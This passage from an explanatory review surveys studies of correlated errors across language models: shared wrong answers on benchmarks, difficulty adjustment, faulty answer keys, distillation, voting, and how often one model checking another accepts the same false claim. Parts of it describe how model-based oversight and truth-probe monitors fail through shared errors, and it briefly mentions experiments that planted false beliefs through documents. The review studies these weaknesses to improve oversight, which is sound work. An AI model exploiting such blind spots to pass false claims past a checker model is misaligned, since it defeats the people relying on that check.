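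Two independent models with 60% accuracy would both be right on 36% of the questions. They would choose the same wrong option on another 0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓, or about 5%, so their expected agreement is 41%. X and Y gave the same answer to six questions, and all six answers were correct. X and Z also gave the same answer to six, but two of those answers were wrong. Both pairs score 0.32, even though X and Y never chose the same wrong answer and X and Z did so every time they were both wrong.

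### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong option, using answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 exam-style questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. On the other, Stanford's HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

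An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found the same pattern in 37 models, with a marked split between proprietary and open ones. The pattern extends beyond exams. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. Two models of average accuracy from different companies tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.65, though such ratings are partly a matter of opinion.

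They then estimated how much various features of a pair of models add to its agreement on wrong answers. The last row of the table combines their separate estimates for each model's accuracy.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

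On HELM, two accurate models from different companies tend to share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. Some pairs gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. Agreement that close probably means the two models have a common origin.

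Gorbett and colleagues also found that model family had a modest effect on shared errors. They trained truth probes on the internal activations of 15 open models and compared which false claims the probes accepted. The error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Overall, the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25), so how models phrase or select an answer does not fully explain shared errors. However, the probes might share some errors because they learned from the same labelled claims.

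### More capable models have more similar errors

The adjusted agreement used above is CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of counting matching answers. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would match if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities.

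The adjustment matters because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models would both be right on 81% of questions if each were 90% accurate, but on only 25% if each were 50% accurate.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer because one model may have learned from the other or be a further-trained version of it. On two collections of difficult questions, the more capable models had clearly higher adjusted agreement. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using a different network architecture, Mamba, did not seem to increase diversity much. Goel and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and do not settle on a cause.

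### The Colombian law test

Newer models often choose the same wrong answers too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the errors are shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option.

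Their description fits two calculations, though. The 87% could be the share of matching pairs, as in Kim and colleagues' figures, or the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If seven of eight failing models choose the same option, the second calculation gives 87.5%, but the first gives 75%, because only 21 of the 28 pairs match. The second calculation would also count a question that only one model misses as 100% agreement. The result is still well above chance for most questions that several models missed, but it does not show that agreement has risen from 60% to 87%.

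Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Models were grouped more by ability than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison included right answers and did not adjust for accuracy. Opus and Gemini got 87% and 90% of the questions right, so they would have agreed on most of them even if their errors were unrelated.

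### Why another study found only 9.6%

*Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan and colleagues, seems to contradict all the findings above. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Tan and colleagues concluded that such errors are mostly specific to one model.

| Study | Answer format | Starting point | What counts as a shared error | Result | Random choice |
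|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Mostly ten options | Both models are wrong | Same wrong option | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Four options | Both models are wrong | Same wrong option | 60% | 33% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | Models that are wrong | Same wrong option | 87% | At least 33% |
| *Too Consistent to Detect* | Free-form | One model repeats a wrong answer 16 times | Other model repeats the error every time | 9.6% | Not reported |

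The main difference is that Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample. Suppose Llama is wrong on 40% of the questions where Qwen repeats an error, gives the same wrong answer as Qwen on 60% of those, and repeats that answer in every sample for 40% of the matches. The overlap is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%. These three percentages are invented, but they show that 60% and 9.6% could describe the same pair of models.

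The answer format also affects how often models make the same mistake. A free-form question allows many more wrong answers, and a list of options may suggest an error that a model would not have produced by itself. Part of the difference between Kim and colleagues' two multiple-choice figures comes from the number of options. Models reached about 34% of the agreement possible beyond chance on the Hugging Face questions, or (42.3 − 12.7)/(100 − 12.7), and 40% on HELM.

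The 9.6% figure also doesn't mean that the errors are independent. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 5% of all questions, and these were independent of Qwen's errors, Llama would make them on only 5% of the questions Qwen got wrong, and would give the same wrong answer on even fewer.

The overlap among all of the first model's errors is more useful for deciding whether to ask a second model, because it includes the cases where the second model is right. When both models are already known to be wrong, agreement on the wrong answer is more informative about whether they share a misconception.

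### Questions that are hard for everyone

Two models will both tend to miss the hardest questions on a test, even if they were trained on different data. Suppose each model gets 90% of the questions right on the easy half of a test and 10% right on the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half. Both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% of the whole test. Since each model is wrong half the time overall, both would be wrong on only 25% of the test if their errors were independent across all the questions. The correlation between their errors is 0.64, all of it due to difficulty.

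*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found high correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between their errors. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Some of the correlation must come from the unpredictability of the events rather than from anything the models learned. For example, if three sensible forecasters each give heads about a 50% chance in a coin toss, they are all about 0.5 too high when it lands tails and about 0.5 too low when it lands heads, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated.

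To separate difficulty from other causes, researchers use item response theory, a method from educational testing. A common version gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

*P*(right) = *F*(*aθ* + *d*)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *F* is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a probability. The residual is the actual result, 1 or 0, minus this prediction. If two models' residuals are correlated, they tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same questions.

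In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) applied this method to 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median adjusted agreement between pairs of models was 0.498. After Zinner modelled difficulty, the median residual correlation was −0.018. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between model families. The report is self-published, and its public data do not allow others to repeat the full analysis. The larger comparison included only about 4% of the possible pairs because the rest had too few questions in common.

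*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it examines both the effect and the limits of the method. It uses the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, and Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so their "difficulty" also includes how tempting each wrong option is.

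Jo and colleagues then showed that the same method can hide real similarity. They trained 57 simple programs, including 40 of a type called random forests, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The random forests seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity appeared when the analysis included the other types of program. OpenAI's models on HELM likewise seemed independent until other companies' models were added, and then seemed correlated.

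This happens because the method uses the models' own answers to set each question's difficulty, so that the predicted number of right answers roughly matches the actual number. If some models do better than predicted on a question, others must do worse, so the average residual correlation is near zero or slightly negative, however similar the models are. Zinner's median of −0.018 is therefore weak evidence that models do not share a common bias.

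The distinction between difficulty and bias also fails for misconceptions. Suppose 50 models all learned from web pages that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The analysis would rate the question as very hard, leaving no correlation to explain. But the question is hard for those models because of their training data. Difficulty is an alternative explanation only if something else makes the question hard, such as a long calculation or obscure wording.

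Jo and colleagues could not tell from the HELM leaderboard data whether the models are independent or all similar in the same way. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor type of question explained well. The clusters followed the models' origins, such as a common family or contributor, which is evidence that difficulty alone does not explain the models' similarity. However, a richer statistical model could explain even this pattern, because Jo and colleagues prove that some set of hidden factors always can. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which factors count as an innocent explanation.

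*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the errors that two chatbot-type models and RoBERTa, an older kind of language model with different training, made in classifying documents. In one task, both chatbots were wrong on 52% of the documents that at least one of them got wrong, compared with about 13% if their errors were independent. The overlap with RoBERTa was only 24%. If the chatbots shared errors just because the documents were hard, RoBERTa should have missed more of the same ones. But researchers usually train RoBERTa on labels from the same annotators who supply the answer key, so it may have learned the annotators' habits, which the chatbots had no chance to learn.

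### Answer letters and tempting options

Some models favour a particular letter when they lack the answer to a multiple-choice question. If two models both pick "A" for this reason, their answers match without reflecting any shared belief about the subject.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the right answer to a different letter each time. The study looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would explain. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the right answer and had little to do with the question. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order.

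Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. A model that guesses according to a fixed letter preference can do this at most once in 256 questions. A borderline effect remained, but it disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The test recorded only whether answers were right, not which wrong option a model chose. It also allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, so it would not have detected a misconception common to all 24 models. Ali's result is a reason to check for letter preferences, but it doesn't show that they produced the agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

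A moderate preference for certain answer letters would add little to the agreement between models. If two models each choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, they match 37.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if they chose evenly. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), pairs of models answering questions about images chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of their joint errors. When the researchers shuffled the answers across questions, the figure fell to between 26% and 27%. Shuffling preserves each model's letter preferences, so those preferences explain only a small part of the agreement. Ding (2026) ran a similar check on GPT and Claude models in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, but used only 46 questions, too few to be conclusive.

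Models also share errors on estimation questions, which have no lettered options to choose from. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate roughly. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high had an error of +2. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

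Question difficulty is a less complete explanation for these errors because the models err in the same direction. A hard question should make estimates less accurate, but it need not make every model's estimate too high. Something about the question, or what the models have learned, pushes their estimates the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič say they cannot tell whether the cause is similar training text, how the questions were constructed, or errors in the answer key.

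Tempting options are harder than letter preferences to separate from the effects of training data. Test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and some are close enough to the truth to attract anyone who knows part of the answer. In the Colombian test, models often missed questions whose right answer was "none of the above" or "both" because they preferred a concrete option. That is a shared test-answering habit rather than a false belief about the law. But a wrong option may also be tempting because many texts repeat it. To tell these cases apart, one could remove the options, ask the question in several other ways, and check whether the models still make the same claim.

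### When the answer key is wrong

When an answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong and appear to share an error. Such cases make up a larger share of recorded errors as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors.

Suppose two equally accurate models answer four-option questions, make independent errors, and choose at random among the wrong options. The table shows how often they would appear to give the same wrong answer when both count as wrong.

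| True accuracy of both models | All keys correct | 5% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 35% |
| 70% | 33% | 43% |
| 90% | 33% | 78% |

Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, their errors are independent, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of the questions. Both models will be wrong on only about 10 of the 950 questions with correct keys. On the other 50, both will give the true answer about 40 times, and the test will count each of these as a shared error. Wrong keys could therefore cause part of the rise in shared errors as accuracy increases, even if the models have no misconceptions in common.

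Wrong answer keys affect tests of the strongest models. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra research problems in theoretical physics and at first counted several of its answers as errors. After the experts corrected their solutions, all of those answers turned out to be right, which left only one failure when the model worked under realistic conditions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates real model errors from cases where the grading program rejects a correct answer, for instance because it is in an equivalent mathematical form, and from cases where the question or the reference solution is defective. Either problem can cause several models to be marked wrong on the same question even though they answered correctly.

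But in one large audit of cybersecurity tests, most of the popular answers that disagreed with the answer key were real errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An automated check against sources covered 998 of them. The key was right in 65.4% of cases and wrong in 23.8%. In the rest, both answers were wrong or the check was inconclusive. Similarly, when Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their estimation questions, they flagged 5.5% as possible key errors, and removing those changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

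Faulty answer keys can also hide shared errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that test makers often copy mistakes from older question sets without noticing. One reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels Land's method detected, compared with 38% for similar models, perhaps because it had learned from the test. If several models learned the same wrong key, the test would mark their shared error correct.

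### Common text, common teachers and similar post-training

Competing companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so their models have probably learned many of the same false claims and outdated facts, and have many of the same gaps in knowledge. This is the most natural explanation for shared misconceptions, and it fits the finding that models from the same developer agree only slightly more than models from different developers. But most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely measure the overlap.

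Models can also copy errors from each other. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested whether this passes on a specific mistake. The researchers trained a teacher on lists, 2.2% of which they had cut off after the seventh item, and the teacher made the resulting error in 2.25% of its answers. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's full range of outputs, including rare ones, made the error about two thirds as often. A student trained with an objective that mainly penalises outputs the teacher would be unlikely to give did not make the error in any of 6,400 answers.

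In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), programs that classify particle collisions repeated more of their teacher's mistakes after distillation in all 30 pairs tested. They also made fewer mistakes overall, so a developer could reasonably accept the inherited ones. The study didn't involve false beliefs about the world, but it shows that distillation can create shared errors between models that were never trained on the same original text. If the teacher's errors came from biased text, the student inherits the bias without being trained on that text.

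Post-training may also make models more alike. Companies reward similar qualities in an answer, and Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with ability in instruction-tuned models. Post-training might have taught these models the same facts, or only the same way of choosing an answer when unsure. Comparing each model's answers to the same questions before and after post-training would help distinguish these explanations.

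### What would show that training data are the cause

A convincing experiment would change the training text and keep everything else the same. Researchers could train several models from scratch with the same architecture, amount of text and post-training. In some pairs, both models would learn from text containing a chosen set of falsehoods, while in others only one model would. If the text causes the shared mistakes, both models in the first pairs should repeat the falsehoods when asked the same questions, but only one model in each of the other pairs should. Varying the architecture or post-training while keeping the text fixed would then show how much each contributes.

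A cheaper study could use open models with published training data. Researchers would count how often each wrong answer appears in that data and test whether the counts predict which wrong answers the models share. They would also need to correct errors in the answer keys, rotate the order of the multiple-choice options or remove them, and compare the models' errors with those of people or other models that had not learned from the same text.

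The studies of agreement between models all compared finished models that differ in many ways at once. Several say that the cause of the agreement is unknown, and *Too Consistent to Detect* calls for controlled experiments to find it.

There is good evidence, however, that the mechanism exists. The experiments with planted beliefs showed that documents alone can give a model a false belief, and the method worked on models from Meta, Alibaba and Anthropic. A natural example is "vegetative electron microscopy", the meaningless phrase from a scanning error, which turned up in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Two companies' models are unlikely to have produced the same phrase independently, and neither a letter preference nor a hard exam question could explain it. The proportion of shared errors that arise this way is still unknown.

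## What agreement between models shows about truth

Someone who gets the same answer from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may see no reason to check it, and companies often use one model to check another's work. The more likely the models are to give the same wrong answer, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the answer is true.

### Why many judges can beat one

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge. Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), for a total chance of 78.4%. With 25 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

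The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. It also assumes that each judge is right more than half the time. If each were right only 30% of the time, the majority of 25 judges would be wrong about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the judges all learned from the same books. On three quarters of the questions the books are right, and each judge answers correctly 90% of the time. On the other quarter the books repeat a myth, and each judge answers correctly only 10% of the time. The average judge still scores 70%, but the majority of 25 scores 75%, because it is right on almost all of the first group and wrong on almost all of the second. Adding more judges won't raise that score. Even when all 25 agree, they are right only 75% of the time, whereas 25 independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right.

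A standard formula for averages gives a rough idea of how many independent judges a correlated group is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the book example, *ρ* is 0.57, so the 25 judges provide less information than two independent judges would. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar result for real models, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

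### Polling five models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes language models more truthful. They drew 25 answers to each question, at each of two temperatures, from each of five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Every question had two possible answers; 100 were about facts, 100 about common sense, 100 about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 were from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts.

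The researchers compared five ways of combining the answers. These included taking a simple majority vote, choosing the answer given with the highest stated confidence, weighting each vote by its confidence, and weighting each vote by how popular the model expected the answer to be.

The fifth, called "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. It is meant for questions where a minority knows the right answer and knows that most people get it wrong. For example, if people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 80% might say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes, so the average prediction might be that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks it.

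None of the five methods consistently beat a single answer, whether the votes came from one model or from all five models together (125 votes per question). The table shows results for repeated answers from one model at a time, averaged over the models tested.

| Questions | Single answer | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
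| Common sense | 64% | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| Future events | 51% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Expert exam | 20% | 19% | 16% | 19% |

Two of these rows provide little evidence about whether errors are correlated. On future events, the models did no better than a coin toss, and on the expert exam they did much worse, partly because its makers left out questions that leading models could already answer. Condorcet's calculation gives no reason to expect a benefit from voting in either case.

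The factual questions are a fairer test. If every answer had a 72% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a majority vote of 25 answers would be right about 99% of the time. The vote was actually right 74% of the time. With only 100 questions, the researchers could have missed a gain of a few points, but not a gain of 27 points.

The drop on the common-sense questions is harder to interpret. Three of the four models tested on them lost more than 23 points through voting, which could happen only if votes were nearly even on many questions. But changing the temperature changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases, which suggests that close votes were rare. The way the answers were scored may explain part of the drop.

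### Agreement about random strings

Models might agree only because they know the same facts. To test this, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked the models to choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, but some pairs still tended to choose the same letter. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the highest value was 0.35. If both models in a pair chose each letter equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they matched on about 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance.

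Kappa corrects for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in the string.

No training text could have taught the models which letter belongs with a random string, so shared facts cannot be the only reason that models agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that similar designs and built-in tendencies also play a part. But shared training data could still be the sole cause, because models learn habits as well as facts from text. The experiment also doesn't show how much these habits affect answers to real questions, though they probably matter most when a model hasn't learned the answer.

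### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model in a group gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. The accuracy of any such method therefore cannot exceed 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this limit to majority votes and to routers, programs that decide which model should answer each question.

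Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so even choosing the best model for each problem would score only 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which left a possible gain of up to 11.2 points. On an easier set of questions with 15 models, Chen tried four routers, which choose a model for each question, and none achieved more than about a tenth of the available gain. One router, GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths but picked the best overall model every time.

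Researchers usually report error correlations between pairs of models, but these don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose X, Y and Z each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one error in common. All three might miss question 1, and each might also miss a different one of the remaining questions. Choosing among their answers could then get at most 75% of the questions right. Alternatively, X and Y might miss question 1, X and Z question 2, and Y and Z question 3, while none misses question 4. At least one model is then right on every question, so choosing perfectly among their answers would get 100%, although a majority vote would get only question 4 right. The correlations between pairs are the same in both cases.

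On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that the 67 models would all fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed 5.2%. Chen attributes the gap to some problems causing all the models to fail at once. If 5% of problems do this and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest, two models are both wrong on 5% + 95% × 0.2², or 8.8%, of the problems. Five models are all wrong on 5.03%, and adding more models never brings the figure below 5%.

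A misconception that every model had learned would have this effect, but so would a problem too hard for any of them or a mistake in the answer key. The observed rate is also based on only 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

Answer options can inflate the ceiling, the share of questions that at least one model gets right. Chen gave a group of models 79 difficult science questions. With four options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, all the models were wrong on 10 questions. If 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a question is less than one in a million, so a lucky guess can hide a question that none of them can answer, and a vote would not show which guess was right.

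Combining different models helped a little when they were about equally good. In one test, three such models together beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. When Chen took every group of three from the 15 models, good and bad together, the majority answer scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one.

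### How often two models accept the same false claim

When one model checks another, the dangerous case is false agreement, where both accept the same false claim. The earlier formula for how often two models are both wrong, which follows from the definition of correlation, gives the rate of false agreement.

Consider only false claims. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of the two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation *ρ* is this covariance divided by their standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).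 Rearranging gives

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the first model accepts 20% of false claims, the second accepts 10%, and *ρ* is 0.3. Then *p*₁*p*₂ is 2%, the square root is 12%, and FA is 2% + 0.3 × 12%, or 5.6%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 200. The second rejects 144 of these and accepts the other 56. If the two models' errors were independent, the second would accept only 20.

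A less correlated checker is not always better. If we replace the second model with one that has a correlation of only 0.2 but accepts 20% of false claims, FA rises to 4% + 0.2 × 16%, or 7.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, to measure how often pairs of models accepted the same false claims. They compared each model's answers with those of its truth probe, after adjusting the model's answers so that both accepted the same number of claims. The claims covered simple facts, the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, questions about short passages, and film reviews. Pairs of models accepted 13.3% of the false claims together, and pairs of probes accepted 9.1%.

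Most of the improvement came from the formula's first term, *p*₁*p*₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The term containing the correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their errors were no more independent.

On TruthfulQA, probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2%. The probes learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers, and because the wording of those answers often reveals which are correct, the probes may have picked up on wording rather than truth. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the models contain the truth about many of the myths they accept.

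Pairing models from different families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, even though such pairs have less correlated errors. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a model to check another would therefore do better to measure the two models' shared errors on claims with known answers than to pick a model from a different company.

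### Checking a claim against its opposite

The formula requires known answers, which a user checking a new claim does not have. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove some shared errors without them. They take two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

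In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Their answers are then as consistent as those of two models that judge both claims correctly, so the check misses these errors.

The number of shared errors the check catches depends on the model and the subject. The check catches most of them when a model tends to say yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency, the check caught 30% to 78% of false agreements between the models' answers, depending on the set of claims, and 5% to 77% for probes.

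Checking whether a model accepts a statement and rejects its negation is least useful for honest errors. A model that believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will pass, and so will a second model that has learned the same myth. The check also requires that exactly one of the two statements be true. "Coffee is good for you" and "Coffee is bad for you" could both be false, or both be true of different people.

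### What a second model's activations add

*Too Consistent to Detect* reports more encouraging results for using two models. A model's own activations are a weak guide to the errors it repeats every time, and a probe on another model's activations improves detection. The table shows how much different second models helped find such errors in Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions. The probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825.

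| Second model | AUROC of second model's probe alone | AUROC of both combined | Weight given to second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from using a larger model. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination did not use the original model at all. The two small models also helped, but only by one or two hundredths.

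Gorbett and colleagues found no benefit from combining two models' activations, which seems to contradict this. They trained a detector to find the false claims among those that two probes had both accepted. It had an average AUROC of 0.824 with both models' activations and did slightly better with only the more useful model's. But disagreement is one of the main ways a second model helps, and they had already removed every claim on which the probes disagreed, while *Too Consistent to Detect* kept those cases.

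In both studies, stronger models found more errors. A strong model can therefore help to check a weaker one, but the strongest models have no stronger model to check them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, ordinary truth probes, with an AUROC of 0.90, found shared errors better than the specialised detector did. Detectors are also much less useful on unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers trained their detector on other sets of claims, its AUROC fell to about 0.65.

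### Averaging numerical estimates

Pooling works better when the answers are numbers and the models err in different directions. If one model estimates 80 and another 120, and the truth is 100, their average is right. Chen's ceiling does not apply here, because neither model gave the average as its answer.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate eight quantities, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. They pooled ten answers from each model. On all eight questions, the error of the pooled average was smaller than the average error of the individual answers. The largest improvement was on the subway, where the error fell from 109.5% of the true value to 72.1%.

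The error of an average cannot exceed the average error of the individual estimates. Averaging reduces the error only when some estimates are too high and others too low. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated a company's 2024 share price 30 times from earlier prices. The true figure was $184.63 and every estimate was too low, so averaging them left the mean error unchanged at $41.63. GPT-5 and Gemini also guessed too low on average, and pooling all three models' estimates still left an error of $27.70.

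The pooled average was more accurate than all three models' individual averages on three of the eight questions. On the other five, either Claude's or Gemini's average was more accurate than the pooled one, but a user would not have known in advance which model to trust. On the subway question, Claude's average was off by 41% and Gemini's by 403%, so pooling protected against relying on a very bad estimate.

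In *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), three models estimated the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the three estimates beat 68% of individual guesses. This is partly guaranteed, since the middle of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. But the models also had different biases. In one example, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL tended to guess too low and Llama 3.2 too high, and the median was closer to the truth than any one model. Sampling the same models repeatedly at higher temperatures did not significantly improve the estimates. The pooled estimates were still rough, with an average error of 45% for prices even when the models saw the product's name.

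These gains depend on how much the models' biases differ, which varies with the question. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 open models on rough estimates and found error correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. By the formula above, averaging all 15 is equivalent to averaging only about one and a half independent models.

### Models that discuss a claim

Another approach is to have models exchange answers until they agree. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested this with eight small models, from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each group had 12 copies of one model. In each of eight rounds, every copy received a neighbour's estimate of how likely a claim was to be true, then revised its own. Some of the claims were popular falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

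For four of the eight models, groups of copies drifted towards high confidence in false claims. The copies of Qwen2.5 7B ended up giving false claims an average probability of 73%, and the copies of Gemma-3 4B gave them 79%. Changing which copies could communicate made little difference.

The cause was a small bias in how the models responded to each other. If every exchange adds two percentage points to a group's average confidence, a group that starts at 30% reaches 90% after 30 rounds, regardless of the evidence. The bias was much larger in Qwen2.5 0.5B, where a single exchange raised the average confidence of two copies by about 23 points for true claims and 25 for false ones, so the added confidence did not distinguish true claims from false ones.

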